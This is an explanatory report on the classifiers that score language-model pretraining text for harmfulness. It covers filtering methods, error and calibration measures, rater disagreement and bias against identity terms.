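# Errors and biases of classifiers that score pretraining text for harmfulness

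## How pretraining text is scored for harm

A language model gains most of its knowledge by training to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text called the pretraining corpus. This first stage produces a base model, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions or behave as an assistant and generates text that resembles its training data. Most of that data comes from the web, much of it through Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 250 billion pages. The web contains slurs, threats and pornography as well as recipes and encyclopaedia entries.

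Many developers run a harm scorer over the corpus before training. A harm scorer is any automatic system that gives text a number or label for harmfulness, from a list of forbidden words to a language model with billions of parameters. The developers then delete the text that scores as harmful, mark it, or change how much weight it gets in training. Some of the scorers' mistakes follow a pattern. Harmless sentences that mention gay people or Muslims can receive high scores, as can harmless sentences in some dialects, while politely worded hostility often receives low scores. The base model learns from the resulting corpus, so these mistakes affect what it learns.

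Pretraining corpora are too large for people to score by hand. In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) describe an open English corpus of three trillion tokens and more than four billion documents, which they produced from about 200 terabytes of raw text. They call full manual inspection of the corpus infeasible.

### From document to decision

To score a corpus for harm, the developer chooses a unit of text (a page, a paragraph, a sentence), a method for scoring each unit, a threshold above which a unit counts as harmful, and an action to take on the units above it.

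To filter web pages for Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues split them into sentences, gave each sentence a harm score between 0 and 1, and deleted those scoring above 0.4, keeping the rest of the page. This removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the content. They also tested a much stricter threshold of 0.0004, which removed between 29.1% and 34.9%. Small test models generally did better on standard benchmarks after the stricter filtering, but the team chose 0.4 because the stricter threshold would have left them with too few tokens.

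Other developers use graded scales. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) treats a document as harmful if it scores 3 or higher, which gives a flag rate (the share of texts that a scorer marks as harmful, rightly or wrongly) of 4.7%. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which uses a Portuguese corpus, reports 2.9 million documents with toxicity scores above 3, which is under 1% of the 372 million it kept. The lower rate doesn't show that the Portuguese web is less toxic, because the classifiers differ and *Tucano 2 Cool* separated out toxic documents only after several rounds of quality filtering had reduced the corpus.

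The unit of text being scored matters as much as the threshold. Most classifiers were trained on short comments, but web pages are much longer. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) scored each sentence separately and averaged the scores when they needed one for a whole document. If a developer instead submits a long page whole to Perspective API, the most widely known commercial scorer, the score reflects only the page's opening lines, because the API reads only the first 501 characters.

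### The families of scorer

The crudest scorer is a blocklist, a list of words whose presence alone causes removal. The best-known one comes from the stock-photo company Shutterstock, whose engineers wrote it to keep embarrassing suggestions out of the site's search box and recommendations. The notes to Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* call the selection subjective and give the test for inclusion as "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" It has 403 entries by the count in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024). The list learned from no data at all. It entered language modelling through *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the Google paper behind the C4 corpus, which discarded any page containing any word on it. A word that a company would rather not suggest to its customers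 is a different thing from a word that makes a whole page unfit to learn from, and the C4 rule treats the two as the same. (*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), an audit of C4, offers a version without the blocklist step for comparison.)

Small text classifiers learn from labelled examples. Dolma's two scorers use fastText, a library for lightweight classifiers that can process billions of sentences on ordinary processors. They were trained on Jigsaw Toxic Comments, a public set of forum comments with tags such as "threat", "insult", "obscene" and "identity hate". Soldaini and colleagues trained a "hate" detector by counting every tagged comment as a positive example unless "obscene" was its only tag. They trained an "NSFW" (not safe for work) detector by counting the obscene comments as positives. Despite its name, the NSFW detector catches toxic remarks on sexual or obscene topics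 and would not catch sexual content in general, as they point out.

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched the commercial Perspective API in 2017, after a collaboration with the Wikimedia Foundation, to help publishers such as the New York Times moderate reader comments. It returns a score between 0 and 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make people leave a discussion. That definition makes sense for a comment section but has no obvious meaning for a medical leaflet or a novel. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model was trained on 38 million records in 18 languages and that Jigsaw did not document who labelled them or how. It also reports that, among 241 papers that use or study the service, 29 used it to filter training data.

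Jigsaw will run Perspective until 31 December 2026 and will not help users migrate to another service, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Developers who filtered a corpus with Perspective will not be able to rescore that corpus after the shutdown. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets of text as a partial record.

Detoxify, a neural classifier, is the most used open-source alternative. It consists of existing language models trained further on data from three public competitions run by Jigsaw. The version used in Korbak and colleagues' experiments builds on RoBERTa, a language model of 124 million parameters, and was trained on the competition dataset that Jigsaw designed to expose unintended bias. Perspective, Detoxify and Dolma's classifiers were thus all either made by Jigsaw or trained on comment data that Jigsaw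 released. Their agreement about a sentence is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent classifiers would be.

Developers of chat products trained guardrail models to check prompts and replies as they passed, labelling each one safe or unsafe under a written policy. Meta's Llama Guard is the standard example. Its user supplies the policy as part of the prompt, so the definition of harm can change without retraining. Hartmann and colleagues count this as an improvement but observe that it lets whoever writes the prompt define harm. Guardrail models and pretraining filters can disagree sharply. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) ran both kinds on the same sentences. The filters did not flag an advertisement for cannabis sweets, while Llama Guard labelled it "unsafe" and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard labelled it "controversial".

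A reward model measures harm even less directly. People compare alternative replies to the same prompt, and the model learns to score the preferred reply higher. In 2022, OpenAI trained one to steer the later training of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The score measures how preferable a reply is, which mixes harmlessness with helpfulness, tone and much else. Korbak and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any function that scores text for preferability. Their reward model for toxicity was Detoxify's probability with the sign reversed.

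In a newer approach that cuts across these families, a large language model labels a sample of the corpus, and a small classifier learns to reproduce its labels with less computation. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, needed a scorer for digitised books and newspapers, mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries, because a classifier made for modern web text did badly on them. They had Meta's Llama 3.1 grade two million passages from 0 to 3 on five kinds of harm, including religious bias and violence, and trained a classifier called Celadon on about 640,000 of the results. They tuned the procedure against human annotations of only 15 passages, which is very few for a dataset this large, though the published prompt and data at least let others check it.

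### Removing, tagging and reweighting

The most common action is to remove harmful text before training, which is usually called filtering. The amount removed depends on the unit of text being filtered. C4 removes a whole page if it contains one listed word, while Dolma removes only the sentence that scores high.

Tagging keeps harmful text in the training data. The developer places a control token, a special symbol, before each piece of text to record its score. If a forum page contains a civil sentence followed by an insult, the first gets a "good" symbol and the second a "bad" one, and the model trains on the text and the symbols together. Afterwards the developer starts each request with the "good" symbol, and the model continues with the sort of text that followed that symbol in training. This is called conditional training, and Korbak and colleagues found that it gave the best balance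 of low toxicity and preserved ability among the five methods they compared. According to Arnett and colleagues, Google used a form of tagging in its commercial model PaLM 2, turning scores from a fixed version of Perspective into control tokens for part of the corpus.

Reweighting also keeps the text but changes how strongly the model learns from it. One version that Korbak and colleagues tested, reward-weighted regression, multiplies each sentence's contribution to the training objective by exp(R/β), where R is the sentence's reward and β is a constant that the developer sets. With Detoxify as the scorer, R is minus the probability that the sentence is toxic. If β is 1, an insult with a toxicity of 0.9 counts about 41% as much as a harmless sentence with a toxicity of 0. If β is 0.1, the insult counts about one eight-thousandth as much, which is almost the same as filtering it out.

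Some developers combine these main options or go beyond them. Arnett and colleagues propose attaching a content warning, in effect a plain-language tag, to mildly toxic passages and having a model rewrite the most toxic ones.

### What developers disclose

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) is the first systematic survey of these practices. It covers 55 technical reports on English-language models, found by starting from six public leaderboards and following references. (The paper's intermediate counts, 47 reports and then 13 more, add up to 60.) It groups the strategies in these reports into eight kinds.

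| Strategy | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Takes text only from established collections | BERT: Wikipedia and a book corpus |
| Document seeding | Picks web pages by a rule of thumb | OpenWebText: links with at least three Reddit upvotes |
| Quality-based | Drops pages too unlike a reference set | GPT-3 |
| Toxicity classifier | Drops text that a classifier scores as toxic | Dolma |
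| Rule-based | Drops text that matches a word list or similar rule | C4 |
| URL blacklist | Drops listed websites | Falcon |
| Human in the loop | Involves people in choosing or labelling sources | BLOOM |
| Safety policy | Applies its own internal policy | Gemini |

Only some of these strategies score text for harm. The first two select sources, and Stranisci and Hardmeier acknowledge that taking text from authoritative collections is hardly filtering at all. The quality-based strategy selects text that resembles good writing and removes harmful text only incidentally. The survey lists another ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, as "not mentioned" because their reports don't mention filtering, so their developers may or may not have filtered.

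The survey also describes a trend. Early models such as BERT took no account of harmful content. A second generation filtered for it and published the methods, and more recent developers tend to withhold both scripts and results. The periods are rough: the authors credit the second generation to a critique of large language models that appeared in 2021, yet their example of it, C4, is older than that. The move towards secrecy is easier to accept, since the reports themselves bear it out. Google's account of harm filtering for its Gemma models, for instance, takes up a single short paragraph, which mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers" and names none. Poor documentation breeds confusion among researchers, too. Stranisci and Hardmeier list DeepMind's Gopher among the models whose training involved Perspective, while Arnett and colleagues state that its filter was Google SafeSearch,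 which mainly targets pornography. (The second half of the survey paper, a benchmark of seven filters, measures whose names the filters remove.)

Reports from 2026 also give little detail about harm filtering. In November, the American company Reflection released Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how its corpus was prepared, including a web portion that began as 245 billion raw pages. The report discusses at length the classifiers that rank those pages for quality, with several separate tests of their accuracy and a comparison against two public alternatives. Its only paragraph on harm says that automated filtering removed "not safe for work" content and scrubbed personal information. It doesn't name a harm scorer or give a threshold or the share of text removed. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) is slightly more specific. It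 says that a classifier built on BERT targeted "policy-prohibited data", but doesn't spell out the policy.

Smaller projects often explain more about their filtering. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a German model for mobile phones, names the public blacklist of websites it uses. It still uses a word list, but removes a document only when profane words make up more than a set proportion of it, so a single swear word is no longer enough to exclude a page. *Tucano 2 Cool* kept the 2.9 million documents it excluded as a separate part of the corpus, for later research on toxicity in Portuguese.

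## What counts as an error

A harm scorer that gives a yes-or-no decision on each document can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless text that the scorer flags, such as a leaflet on breast screening that contains a blocklisted word. A false negative is a harmful text that the scorer doesn't flag. Researchers report these errors as rates. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the scorer flags. Recall is the share of harmful texts that it flags, so every false negative lowers recall. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful.

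The flag rate is the share of texts that a classifier flags, rightly or wrongly. Developers can compute it without knowing which texts are harmful, which helps explain why those who publish any figure tend to publish this one. A high flag rate does not mean that a filter catches much of the harmful text. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained a quality filter on Wikipedia pages, using the method described for GPT-3. It removed 15% of the sentences in their web sample but only 6.5% of the harmful ones.

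The distribution of a scorer's errors also matters. A scorer is biased if its errors are concentrated on particular groups or topics. If it wrongly flags 2% of recipes, 2% of sermons and 2% of match reports, its errors are random with respect to topic, and the developer loses some data but keeps the same mix of topics. If instead 2% of the harmless pages discuss one particular religion, and the scorer wrongly flags all of those and nothing else, the false-positive rate is still 2%, but the corpus loses every harmless page about that religion.

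Proxy error is a difference between what the scorer measures and the harm that its users want to measure. According to Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, the API's models score a phrase by the impact it may have in a conversation. A courteous guide to credit-card fraud would not drive anyone out of a conversation, so a toxicity scorer would be correct to give it a low score. A developer who relied on that score to filter out fraud manuals would still let the guide into the corpus.

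### Three comparisons behind an accuracy figure

An accuracy figure measures how well a scorer agrees with some reference, so readers need to know what the reference is. The scorer may not match its labels, the labels may not match people's judgement, and that judgement may not match the harm at issue. A scorer can be free of one of these errors and still have the others.

In *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft wrote a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort web pages into "safe", "topical" (discussing a harm, as a suicide-prevention page does) and "toxic" (promoting it). They then used the resulting labels to train a much smaller classifier, HarmFormer. Measured against those labels, HarmFormer has a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.81 on toxic pages. The prompt has a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79 when measured against labels from human experts.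 Agreement between the two experts was 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

HarmFormer's 0.88 therefore means that 88% of the pages it flags would be labeled toxic by GPT-4o, but not necessarily by an expert. Most of its false positives were pages that only report a hateful or violent incident. With its labeling prompt, GPT-4o also mislabels some such pages, so some of HarmFormer's mistakes come from its labels.

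It is harder to tell whether the experts' judgement matches the harm at issue. They judged whether a page promotes something harmful, but a developer filtering a corpus wants to know what a model will do after training on the page. Mendu and colleagues left testing this to future work. The labelling task in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* is closer to the developer's decision. Its annotators decided whether to remove each text, rather than rating its toxicity, and could name the harm of keeping it and the harm of removing it.

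### Why rare harm produces wrong flags

Suppose a corpus holds 1 billion documents, 1% of which are harmful. The scorer flags 90% of the harmful documents and has a false-positive rate of 2%. It therefore correctly flags 9 million of the 10 million harmful documents and wrongly flags 19.8 million of the 990 million harmless ones. Only 9 million of the 28.8 million flags are correct, a precision of 31%. More than two thirds of the documents the developer deletes are harmless, even though the scorer classified about 98% of the corpus correctly.

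Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of documents that are harmful. Mendu and colleagues estimate that 4.1% of Common Crawl pages are toxic. At that rate, the same scorer would have a precision of 66%. *BeanCounter* (2024), which describes a corpus of business filings, cites 0.2% for the training data of one of Meta's Llama models. At that rate, precision would fall to 8%. These base rates are also uncertain, because they come from automatic scorers and include the scorers' false positives.

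For the same reason, precision on a test set does not carry over to the web. Mendu and colleagues ran Perspective on the 491 pages that their experts had labelled and found a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.51. But they had picked those pages to cover every kind of harm, and up to a third of them are toxic. Together, these figures imply a false-positive rate of around 6%. If Perspective had the same false-positive rate and recall on Common Crawl, where 4.1% of pages are toxic, only about a quarter of the pages it flagged would be toxic. Its true precision there is probably higher, since many of the harmless test pages discuss harmful subjects and are unusually hard to judge, but it is very unlikely to be 0.80.

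After a source is cleaned, a larger share of the passages a classifier still flags are false positives. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate text from language models, including passages that Perspective had scored above 0.75. Among the high-scoring passages from models that had been strongly detoxified, most were false positives, because these models produced little toxic text and Perspective still flagged some harmless text.

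### Unequal flag rates and unequal error rates

Audits of harm scorers often compare how frequently a scorer flags texts about different groups. The flag rate for a group mixes two things:

flag rate = (harmful share × recall) + (harmless share × false-positive rate)

The scorer in the last example has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%. If 1% of the texts about one group are harmful, it flags about 2.9% of them (0.9% correctly and 1.98% wrongly). If 5% of the texts about another group are harmful, it flags 6.4% (4.5% correctly and 1.9% wrongly). The second group's flag rate is more than double the first's, even though the scorer has the same recall and false-positive rate for both.

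A biased scorer can also flag both groups at the same rate. If it flagged 6.4% of the texts about each group, with the same recall, its false-positive rate for the group with 1% harmful texts would have to be 5.6%, nearly three times the rate for the other group. To show bias, an auditor therefore needs human verdicts on a sample from each group. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* collected such verdicts on 500 sentences, separately from its flag rates.

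Correcting a classifier's results against human labels can widen or narrow a measured gap between groups. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) compares toxicity in general online communities about AI with toxicity in communities polarised over it. In a labelled sample from the general communities, its detector flagged 3.1% of posts as toxic, while people marked 1.8%. Correcting for the excess widened the gap between the two kinds of community.

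Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, work out how errors affect such comparisons. If a scorer's errors are unrelated to the feature under comparison, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by a factor equal to recall minus the false-positive rate. In the example above that factor is 0.88, so the true gap of 4 percentage points is measured as about 3.5. Only errors that vary with the feature can create a difference where none exists. They can also reverse one, which unrelated errors can't do as long as the scorer flags harmful text more often than harmless text.

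Yue and Vance's own case concerns the word "you". They had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 label 1.25 million news comments that crowd workers had already rated. Among comments the crowd called non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a second-person word and 51% of those with four or more. Replies deep in a thread address someone more often than opening comments do, so toxicity rises by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply under Haiku's labels, while it falls slightly under the crowd's. When Yue and Vance changed "you" to "they" throughout a 5% sample and had Haiku label the comments again, two thirds of the distortion in this trend disappeared. This is good evidence that the pronoun itself causes most of the error, rather than deep replies being ruder in a way the crowd overlooked.

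### From sentences to documents

A developer who scores sentences but wants to keep or drop whole documents needs a rule for combining the scores. The strictest rule drops a document if any sentence is flagged. Suppose the scorer wrongly flags 1% of harmless sentences and its errors are independent. The chance that it flags nothing in a harmless document of 100 sentences is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the filter deletes about 63% of such documents. It deletes just under 10% of harmless documents with ten sentences. To keep the loss of harmless 100-sentence documents to 5%, the scorer could wrongly flag only about one harmless sentence in 2,000.

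The rule is therefore more likely to flag longer documents. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), an audit of ten large corpora, used it and flagged 10.5% of the academic papers in the S2ORC collection, against 5.75% of the pages in C4. Academic papers are unlikely to contain more abuse than the open web, but they are much longer. By the audit's counts, the average S2ORC document has about 5,300 tokens and the average C4 page about 420. Length is probably only part of the explanation, since C4's blocklist had already removed every page with a listed word.

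Errors within a real document are seldom independent. A scorer that misjudges one sentence on a page tends to misjudge others, because the page keeps using the same name, subject or dialect. If the scorer misjudges 20% of the sentences in 5% of the harmless documents and none anywhere else, the sentence error rate is still 1%. The strict rule then deletes about 5% of the harmless 100-sentence documents, instead of the 63% it would delete if errors were independent, but the deleted documents are all of the same kind.

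Korbak and colleagues averaged the sentence scores, so one high score has little effect on a long document. If 99 sentences score 0.02 and one scores 0.95, the average is 0.03, which is below any ordinary threshold. A stray false positive therefore does no damage, but one vicious paragraph in a long page also goes undetected. Averaging cancels only random error. If a scorer adds a little to the score of every sentence in some dialect, the page's average rises by just as much. Deleting single sentences, as Dolma's developers did, limits each mistake to one sentence but can leave gaps in the text.

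### Thresholds and calibration

A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) tried five thresholds between 0.95 and 0.3, and Welbl and colleagues went as low as 0.05. The right choice depends on how much worse it is to keep a harmful document than to lose a harmless one, which can't be determined from the classifier's properties.

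Welbl and colleagues warn against reading a Perspective score as a measure of severity. Perspective's developers calibrate the scores to work as probabilities, so about 70% of all texts that score 0.7 should be toxic. A text that scores 0.7 is more likely to be toxic than one that scores 0.5, but not necessarily more severe. A crude insult, for example, can easily score higher than a veiled threat. A high threshold therefore removes the most recognisable toxicity, which may not be the most severe.

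A scorer stays calibrated only on text similar to the text its developers calibrated it on. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, checked Perspective on tweets sent to candidates in Britain's 2017 general election. They had five trained annotators label the same 1,000 tweets, 50 from each 0.05-wide band of scores. If the scores had been true probabilities, about half of the tweets would have been toxic, but the strictest annotator found only 103 toxic tweets. A tweet with a score of 0.7 had a probability of roughly 0.2 of being toxic.

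Yet Perspective ranked the tweets well. Given one toxic and one non-toxic tweet at random, it scored the toxic one higher about 90% of the time. Vidgen and colleagues could therefore correct the scores by fitting a curve that mapped them to the probabilities implied by the annotators' majority votes. On held-out tweets, the mean squared error of the probabilities (the Brier score) fell from 0.25 to 0.06. This correction makes the scores more accurate as probabilities but doesn't reorder the tweets, so a harmless tweet that outranked an insult will not drop below it.

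A change in base rate alone can make a classifier's scores miscalibrated. Suppose a score of 0.7 correctly indicates a 70% probability of toxicity on a forum where 10% of comments are toxic. Toxic comments must then be 21 times as likely as harmless ones to receive that score. If that ratio stays the same on a source where only 1% of texts are toxic, a text that scores 0.7 has about an 18% probability of being toxic. A developer who reuses a comment-moderation threshold on a mostly harmless web corpus will therefore delete texts that are much less likely to be toxic than their scores indicate.

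### From forum comments to web documents

When a classifier is used on text unlike its training data, usually more than the base rate changes. This is called domain shift, and it happens when a scorer trained on comments rates web pages. For example, *The Pile* (2021), which documents a corpus of that name, used a profanity checker built for English and had to leave out other languages, because the checker flags the German article "die" as profane in any context.

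Computer code also causes trouble. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's report on its Gopher model, found raised toxicity scores for text from the code-sharing site GitHub. It suggests, plausibly, that the classifier may have been uncertain about text so unlike its training data. Smaller differences from the training data matter too. Besides Perspective, Vidgen and colleagues tested a hate-speech classifier whose developers had gathered their training tweets by keyword. On the election tweets, even its highest scores corresponded to at most a 40% chance of hate. The researchers suspect that abuse of politicians uses different words from those keywords.

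Length is the easiest difference to reduce. Sentences in the *BeanCounter* filings average 54 tokens, close to the length of the texts that toxicity classifiers are trained on, and *BeanCounter* scored each sentence separately. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) cut documents into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each one, because a score for the whole document would have been inaccurate for its parts. But Welbl and colleagues noticed that cutting at a fixed number of tokens can split the last word and leave "ass", which is enough to trigger a classifier. A sentence of the right length is also still out of domain if it comes from a novel or a court judgment, where a threat may come from a character or a defendant.

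### When raters disagree

All of these error rates assume that somebody knows which texts are harmful. In practice the answer comes from human raters, who often disagree.

Raw agreement makes this look better than it is. If two raters each call 10% of texts toxic and pick them at random, they will still agree on 82% of the texts, mostly because both say "not toxic" to nearly everything. A chance-corrected score removes that free agreement:

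κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two raters actually agree on 91% of texts, κ (Cohen's kappa) is 0.09 divided by 0.18, or 0.5. They have closed half the distance between guessing and perfect agreement. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha also copes with missing ratings and with graded scales. (The annotators in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* gave the same answer 85% of the time, for a κ of only 0.46.)

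Published figures for toxicity are mostly low. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) collects several from earlier work, and the table lists them with figures from studies already described. The studies use different statistics and rating scales, so only large differences between their figures are meaningful.

| Raters and texts | Statistic | Agreement | Reported in |
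|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets on a four-point toxicity scale | Fleiss' kappa | 0.25 | *Modeling subjectivity* |
| Election tweets, toxic or not | Fleiss' kappa | 0.37 | Vidgen and colleagues |
| Researchers who knew a definition of hate speech | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.38 | *Modeling subjectivity* |
| Text written by a language model | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.49 | Welbl and colleagues |
| Wikipedia discussion comments | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.50 | *Modeling subjectivity* |
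| Web pages, two experienced specialists | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.77 | Mendu and colleagues |

The specialists in the last row each had more than five years' experience and discussed their disagreements to refine the guidelines. This suggests that training and clear rules help people agree. It doesn't show that the specialists were right, since two people who make the same mistake will still agree.

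Some disagreement between annotators comes from carelessness. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on how people reason about toxic comments in context, sorts its disagreements by cause. In some cases an annotator had made a mistake, in others both answers were correct, and in others the disagreement followed from an earlier one. The rest fitted none of these explanations. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) also cautions that disagreement does not always reflect a real difference in perception.

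When raters disagree, the usual remedy is to train on the majority label. If three raters out of five call a comment harmless, the label is "harmless", and even a classifier that reproduces every label will contradict two of the five. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, describes a method called disagreement deconvolution that estimates how well a classifier performs once such splits count against it. Voting also discards some raters' views more often than others'. *Jury Learning* (2022) points out that the majority overrides minority views when the votes are combined. Keeping the votes separate does not fully solve this, it adds, because ordinary training rewards a model for predicting the largest group. Voting also cannot remove a prejudice that most of the raters share, such as hostility to a dialect.

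The fraction of raters who find a text offensive is also a misleading score when the number of raters varies. In an example from *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021), one text scores 0.33 because one of its three raters finds it offensive, while another scores 0.10 because 100 of its 1,000 raters do. The first text looks more toxic, although only one person objected to it.

Disagreement among human raters gives a baseline for machine error. Yue and Vance compared single crowd raters with the majority of the other raters and found that they flagged 6% to 10% of the comments the majority called non-toxic, depending on how often the comment contained "you". The 2% assumed in the worked example above is therefore generous. But a high overall agreement score does not rule out bias. Yue and Vance prove that a labeller with a κ of 0.9 that flags as many comments as the crowd could report anything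 from a fall of 1.30 percentage points per reply level to a rise of 1.65, because its few errors could all shift the result in the same direction.

### Whether a true label exists

Some researchers doubt that there is a single right answer for raters to find. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), OpenAI's account of its moderation system, cites the linguist Cecilia Ovesdotter Alm's argument that one real "ground truth" is unattainable in subjective tasks and that researchers should model the different interpretations instead. Perspective's definition of toxicity fits this view because it depends on what makes people leave a discussion, which varies from person to person. Welbl and colleagues add that groups with a history of unequal treatment may tolerate offensive speech more.

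The largest piece of evidence is *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021), in which 17,280 Americans rated 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. With other factors held constant, the odds that a rater called a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high if the rater identified as LGBTQ+. They were 0.78 times as high if the rater regularly saw others being targeted, perhaps because such raters had grown used to it. When Perspective gave a comment a 90% likelihood of being toxic, only half of the participants agreed that it was. On this view, two raters can disagree about a comment without either being mistaken. A pretraining corpus has no particular audience, so a developer who adopts one set of labels is choosing whose judgments to apply for everyone.

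The relativist case is strongest for borderline comments, and these studies contain many of them. Kumar and colleagues found some disagreement on 85% of their comments, but they had deliberately included more contested ones. In a pilot, agreement was 90% for comments that Perspective scored below 0.1, 80% for those above 0.9, and as low as about 65% in between. Most of a web corpus scores at the low end, where people seldom disagree.

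Scorers also flag text that no rater objected to. Yue and Vance took the news comments that most raters called non-toxic and picked out the 73% in which no rater had found anything toxic, insulting or otherwise objectionable. Haiku flagged 8% of those with no second-person words and 43% of those with four or more. One sentence it called toxic was "I recommend you also read this awesome article".

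## Bias against text about particular groups

An identity term is a word that names a social group, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "woman". When a classifier scores text as more harmful because it contains one of these terms, its errors fall on harmless text about that group, including what the group's members write about themselves. Errors triggered by the word "you" are spread across everyone who writes replies to other people, because "you" can refer to anyone.

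Early toxicity classifiers at Jigsaw gave unreasonably high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), who worked there, explained this bias in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, and most later work follows their explanation.

### How an identity term becomes a signal

A toxicity classifier learns from labelled comments which words tend to occur in toxic ones. People who abuse a group usually name it, so the classifier learns to treat the group's name itself as evidence of toxicity.

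Suppose that 10% of all training comments are toxic, but 60% of the comments containing a certain identity term are. The term then multiplies the odds of toxicity by

(0.6 / 0.4) / (0.1 / 0.9) = 13.5

The simplest classifiers treat each word as separate evidence and multiply the odds that a text is toxic by that word's factor. If such a classifier gives a neutral sentence a 2% probability of being toxic, the odds are 0.02/0.98, or about 0.020. Adding the identity term raises the odds to about 0.276, a probability of 22%. A filter with a 20% threshold will then delete the sentence, even though it is still neutral.

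At Dolma's threshold of 0.4, the same factor would raise a sentence above the threshold only if its original score was about 0.047 or more. The stricter developer therefore loses far more harmless text about the group, even though the classifier is equally biased for both.

The 60% in this example is close to a real figure. In the Wikipedia discussion comments that Dixon and colleagues used for training, "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments and 0.5% of all comments. In a test sample from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same share, about 58% of the training comments with "gay" were toxic, and the word multiplied the odds of toxicity by about 13. "Muslim" appeared in 0.2% of toxic comments and 0.1% of all comments, so it multiplied the odds by only about 2 and would raise the neutral sentence from 2% to about 4%. "Heterosexual" was slightly rarer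 in toxic comments than elsewhere. A classifier can therefore penalise text about one group heavily and text about another hardly at all, depending on which groups the users of one website insulted.

Most classifiers now in use read words in combination, as Dixon and colleagues' neural network did, so they could in principle learn that "gay" is harmless in "I am a gay man". But they learn this only if the training data contains harmless uses of the word, so that treating every use as harmful increases the training error. By the published percentages, "transgender" appeared in only about 26 of the 127,820 comments used to train Dixon and colleagues' network. Toxic comments also tend to be short, so short harmless sentences about a frequently insulted group are especially scarce.

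An experiment by Dixon and colleagues supports this explanation. Adding 4,620 harmless Wikipedia passages chosen to balance the affected terms made false-positive rates more even across terms, but adding the same number of random Wikipedia passages did not help.

### Template tests and the Jigsaw dataset

To show that a term causes an error, a tester has to keep the rest of the sentence fixed. Dixon and colleagues wrote templates with a gap for the identity term, some harmless ("I am a … person, ask me anything") and some toxic ("I hate all …"). They filled the gaps with about 50 terms to make 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. Every term appears in the same sentences, so the terms themselves cause any difference in error rates between them.

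They summed up the differences in a single number, the false-positive equality difference:

sum over all terms of |overall false-positive rate − false-positive rate for the term|

For Dixon and colleagues' original classifier, the gaps between each term's false-positive rate and the overall rate added up to 74.13. The total for a single classifier could not exceed about 50, since there were about 50 terms and each gap can be at most 1. Dixon and colleagues trained every model ten times, so the figure is probably the sum over all ten runs. If so, the false-positive rate for a typical term differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points.

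This measure works only at one threshold, and it hides which groups suffer. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, replaced it with five measures that need no threshold. Three of them are versions of the AUC, the probability that a scorer ranks a random toxic text above a random harmless one:

- The subgroup AUC takes both texts from those about the group.
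- The BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares harmless texts about the group with toxic texts about anything else. A low value warns of false positives.
- The BNSP AUC compares toxic texts about the group with harmless texts about anything else. A low value warns of false negatives.

The other two, the average equality gaps, compare harmless texts about the group with other harmless texts, and toxic texts about the group with other toxic texts. They range from −0.5 to 0.5, and 0 means the group's scores are not shifted up or down.

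The first public version of Perspective shows why several measures are necessary. On template sentences with "homosexual", its subgroup AUC was 0.98 but its BPSN AUC was 0.43. It separated toxic from harmless sentences almost perfectly when both contained the word, but more often than not it scored a harmless sentence with the word above a toxic sentence without it. A developer who only checked accuracy separately for each group would have missed this error.

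By the sixth version, for which Jigsaw added harmless examples to the training data, the BPSN AUC rose to 0.91 for "homosexual" and from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay". Most harmless sentences with "gay" then scored below the toxic ones, but their average equality gap hardly changed, from 0.48 to 0.47. A gap of 0.47 means that a harmless sentence with "gay" still outscored a harmless sentence without it about 97% of the time.

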